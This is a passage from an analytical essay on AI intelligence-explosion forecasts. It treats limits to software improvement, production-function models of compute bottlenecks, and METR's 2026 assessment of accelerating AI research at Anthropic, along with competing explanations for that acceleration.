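Thorstad warns against extending accelerating curves, since no real quantity becomes infinite. His example is a well-known 1960 model that fitted such a curve to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then its growth slowed, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion. He expects AI to follow a similar course as its developers run short of energy and money or reach physical limits.

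AI will certainly meet limits of this kind, and better software has its own, such as the minimum number of operations a calculation needs. But a limit can be far away. Thorstad's figures for chips show this better than his figures for population. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. This growth is now running into a physical limit, because the parts of a transistor are close to the size of atoms, but it transformed computing first. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the same point about an AI that can manage "only" a few dozen doublings, since two dozen already amount to a factor of about 17 million.

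In the series with *r* = 2, the limit has little effect on when the burst ends. A hundredfold improvement takes a little over 18 months, and a millionfold improvement takes 20 and a half months. Raising the limit by a factor of ten thousand would therefore make the burst ten thousand times larger but delay its end by only two months.

That calculation is too generous, because *r* would probably fall as the remaining improvements became scarce. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 20 doublings away, roughly a millionfold improvement. Let *r* start at 2 and fall by 0.1 with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit:

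| Doublings completed | Total improvement | *r* at that point | Length of the latest doubling | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.9 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 1.5 | 1.8 months | 18 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 1.0 | 0.9 months | 23 months |
| 15 | about 33,000 times | 0.5 | 2.3 months | 30 months |
| 18 | about 260,000 times | 0.2 | 5.6 years | 9.6 years |

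Progress is fastest about halfway to the limit, when *r* passes 1, and then it fades. By the end, returns would have diminished and the runaway would have stopped, but software would have become about 33,000 times more efficient in two and a half years. At a steady six months per doubling, it would have improved only 32-fold.

A burst by a factor of 33,000 is four and a half tenfold steps. Under Greenblatt's conversion, it would raise the AI systems' ability by about 5.4 standard deviations and allow 140 times as many copies. If the systems started at the level of top human experts, that might well be enough to meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. It would not make them thousands of times as intelligent as people, if such a multiple means anything, so Thorstad could be right about the strongest claims and the burst could still be enormous.

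The size of a real burst depends on the distance to the limit, and we know even less about that than about *r*. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could still become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times more efficient once AI has taken over AI research. From this they guess that there is about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of it would. Their range for the limit came largely from asking people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. One of them later agreed with a reader that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also have to include limits closer than a millionfold, where a burst could end after a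 few doublings.

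## Whether AI research is already accelerating, and what could hold it back

If the supply of chips stays fixed, a burst of progress could stall long before software reaches any limit. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it does not add chips for their experiments. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. Sceptics argue that the extra researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for chips.

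### Thinking and experiments

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

*F* = [*α* *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*) *K*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *F* is the total research effort, *L* is cognitive labour from people or AI, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *α* is the weight given to labour. To calculate *F*, we raise *L* and *K* to the power *ρ*, take the weighted average of the results, and raise that average to the power 1/*ρ*.

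The exponent *ρ* determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually express it as the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *σ* is high, researchers can make up for missing compute by thinking harder, for example to choose a few informative experiments instead of running many. When *σ* is zero, every idea needs a fixed amount of compute, so adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing.

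Suppose labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. Let both inputs start at 1, with equal weights. If substitution is easy, with *σ* = 2 and *ρ* = 0.5, research effort becomes

*F* = (0.5 × 100<sup>0.5</sup> + 0.5)<sup>2</sup> = 5.5<sup>2</sup> ≈ 30

If substitution is poor, with *σ* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −1, it becomes

*F* = 1 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 1.98

In the second case, even unlimited labour could only double the effort. The table adds some values in between:

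| Elasticity *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

At *σ* = 1 the formula turns into a simpler one, called Cobb-Douglas, in which effort is *L*<sup>*α*</sup>*K*<sup>1−*α*</sup>.

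The elasticity, *σ*, also changes what runaway progress requires. If *σ* is above 1, progress on fixed chips speeds up when the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1, as before. If *σ* is 1 and the weights are equal, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 41 percent, so *r* has to exceed 2. If *σ* is below 1, effort levels off, and progress can keep speeding up only if improvements get easier to find, which few people expect.

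### What AI companies' spending suggests

A 2025 study tried to measure *σ* from the choices of four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Its researchers estimated each company's staff, wages, research compute and chip rental prices for every year. A company that keeps its costs down should follow the rule

ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + *σ* ln(*w*/*p*)

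where *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. If companies buy a great deal more compute per employee whenever compute gets cheaper relative to wages, *σ* must be high.

The study applied this rule in two ways. The first counted compute in plain operations and gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68 after allowing for rough data. At that value, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 35-fold. The second counted how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. Elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero, the value at which extra labour would add nothing.

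The study's researchers preferred the second version and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, though they did not put much weight on the numbers. For that version, they had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from a report about OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This practically fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the data can't show much about how companies substitute between these experiments and staff. The opposite answers do show that the two sides disagree about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model.

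### Davidson's doubts about an early bottleneck

Tom Davidson, who wrote the forecast of a software intelligence explosion with Houlden, thinks compute is unlikely to hold AI progress back until progress is about ten times faster than today. One of his reasons comes from the 13 years up to 2025, when the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude and the number of researchers grew by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, researchers should have become so scarce that more compute was nearly useless, yet companies still wanted more of both. Davidson concluded that *ρ* should be above −0.2, which corresponds to a *σ* above 0.83 and a limit of at least 32 times the effort. Critics reply that compute also became far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have bought much more of it unless the two inputs could not replace each other at all.

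Davidson admits that this argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less. But he points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so researchers should be able to run fewer experiments at that scale. If those experiments were the scarce input, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. A reader objected that each company could have kept running as many experiments by spending more. For example, a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size, for another $50 million.

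Another argument starts from a hypothetical company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's typical one. This company would presumably progress much more slowly than OpenAI. It would then be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster and better thinking stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. A defender of the bottleneck can answer that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers complain that they have too few. Davidson thinks this is probably the strongest argument against an early bottleneck, but not a decisive one.

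Better algorithms may also reduce the compute that experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the value of *σ*. The 2025 study accepts this point when compute is counted in operations. The argument fails if experiments have to grow along with the models, although a company could stop enlarging its models for a while and improve them at a fixed size.

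### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside organization, looked for an acceleration in AI research at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

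METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise its staff) |
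| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. They think other factors probably mattered more than AI when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. In September, Anthropic said Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its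 AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore judge the benchmark trend but have to trust METR about the 80 percent. Even those who saw everything were unsure, since much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

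Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

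### How much more work the researchers would have to do

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that increase. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence.

If better algorithms and more training compute each contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double that growth. If algorithms contribute two thirds, the factor is two and a half. Cotra assumes a factor of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, effort rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four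 to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the increase needed at present is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But people judge their own productivity poorly. When employees reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the real gain at about 1.55 times, with low confidence. A programmer may write four times as much code without learning four times as much from it. The square-root rule also assumes *σ* = 1, so the calculation is not evidence against a compute bottleneck.

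Data on real research tasks give another reason for caution. Naam looks at tasks from OpenAI's own research and finds that the length of task its agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, a doubling on well-specified tasks overstates how much faster the research itself has become.

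### Other explanations for the faster pace

nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration is the one OpenAI had in 2024, arriving late. On this view, each company sped up when it began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not good enough at the time. If reinforcement learning caused the first break and AI assistance the second, one might expect a company to have gone through both and to be improving four times as fast as it used to. Instead, each company shows a single doubling.

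This explanation fits the public data well. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, but the company's models stayed on their earlier ECI trend in 2026. However, its pretraining loss did begin to fall much faster. The explanation also agrees with METR's view that other factors helped to start the acceleration, but it differs on why the faster pace has continued. METR credits AI, and its reasons are redacted. Reinforcement learning could have contributed at the beginning and AI assistance later.

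A change in the leading company can also make a whole industry seem to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it compares Anthropic only with its own past.

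The new Mythos models, which are larger than Anthropic's earlier ones, could have raised scores once without changing the underlying pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) states that the scores of public models alone are compatible with such a one-time jump, but those of internal models are not. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well.

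More compute for experiments could also explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to *L*<sup>0.55</sup>*K*<sup>0.45</sup>, where *L* is labour and *K* is research compute. With compute unchanged, doubling the pace takes 2<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or about 3.5, times as much labour. If the company also doubles its research compute, it needs only twice as much labour. Tadepalli estimates that, after accounting for the added compute, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not settle how much experiment compute contributed, because the two can grow at different rates. That contribution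 matters for whether progress could run away on a fixed stock of chips, since a company could not then buy its researchers more compute.

### Davidson's three stages

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people might draw from the assessment: that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than they thought, and that progress will keep accelerating after it does. He considers the evidence for the first strong, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He changed his mind only moderately about the second. He divides the feedback loop into three stages, each of which could be weak.

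In the first stage, more capable models supply more research labour. A moderate recent rise in the ECI seems to have brought a large increase in quality-adjusted labour, so Davidson now considers this stage much stronger than he did before. That judgement depends on METR being right about AI's share.

The second stage turns labour into research effort, and a shortage of compute could limit that effort. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace through extra labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which more labour makes hardly any difference. It does not rule out a bottleneck that begins a little later, which he always found more plausible. The production function shows why we can learn little about this from the evidence so far. If labour at Anthropic has increased tenfold, research effort is now 2.4 times its old level if *σ* is 0.71, and 3.2 times if *σ* is 1. We could hardly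 tell these apart in the present data, but effort can never exceed 5.7 times its old level in the first case and has no limit in the second.

Progress might also slow if training runs could not keep growing, because some algorithms help mainly at larger scales. Davidson counts METR's failure to find any coming bottleneck as evidence against such a slowdown. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's finding covers only the next year and that the analysis behind it is redacted.

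The third stage turns effort into more capable models. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger too, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, mainly in reinforcement learning. He also argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this stage instead, since something must explain the faster pace. That is correct about the past year, but one very productive discovery does not show that the next ones will be as productive. If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration is weak evidence about whether the loop can sustain itself. Davidson concludes that it "could go either way".

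### A lasting speed-up or continuing acceleration

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even if AI has doubled the pace of AI research, the acceleration may not compound.

A one-time increase in researchers' productivity would not even keep progress at twice its old pace. Suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving. With equal weights and *σ* = 1, research effort would rise 3.2 times. Progress would speed up at once, then gradually return to its old rate as improvements became harder to find. With an *r* of 1.2, software would end up about four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, a gain equal to about 16 months of progress at 2.8-fold a year. So if AI is the main reason that progress has stayed fast, its contribution must have kept growing.

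Full automation could make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate. As an illustration, suppose that research compute doubles every year, human staff double every two years, and *r* is 1. Research effort then grows by the average of the two, 0.75 doublings a year, and so does software efficiency. Once AI does all the research, the number of researchers grows with both the chips and the software instead of with hiring. If software doubles *g* times a year,

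*g* = ½(*g* + 1) + ½

which gives *g* = 2. Software now improves 2.7 times as fast as before and continues at that rate. Davidson likewise expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerates further, and he thinks society could not cope with that.

For the pace to keep rising in this example, *r* would have to be at least 2, or better software would have to make experiments cheaper as well as adding researchers. The difference takes time to become visible. The table compares a pace that stays at twice the old one with a pace that doubles again every year:

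| Time since the pace first doubled | Constant pace: years of old progress | Pace doubling every year: years of old progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 6 |
| 3 years | 6 | 14 |
| 4 years | 8 | 30 |

METR's estimate covers only the first of these years. By dprkay's reading of the chart, Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year. If the change came mainly from reinforcement learning, that rate should stay roughly constant or fall through 2027. If AI is doing a growing share of the research and compute does not hold it back, the rate should keep rising.
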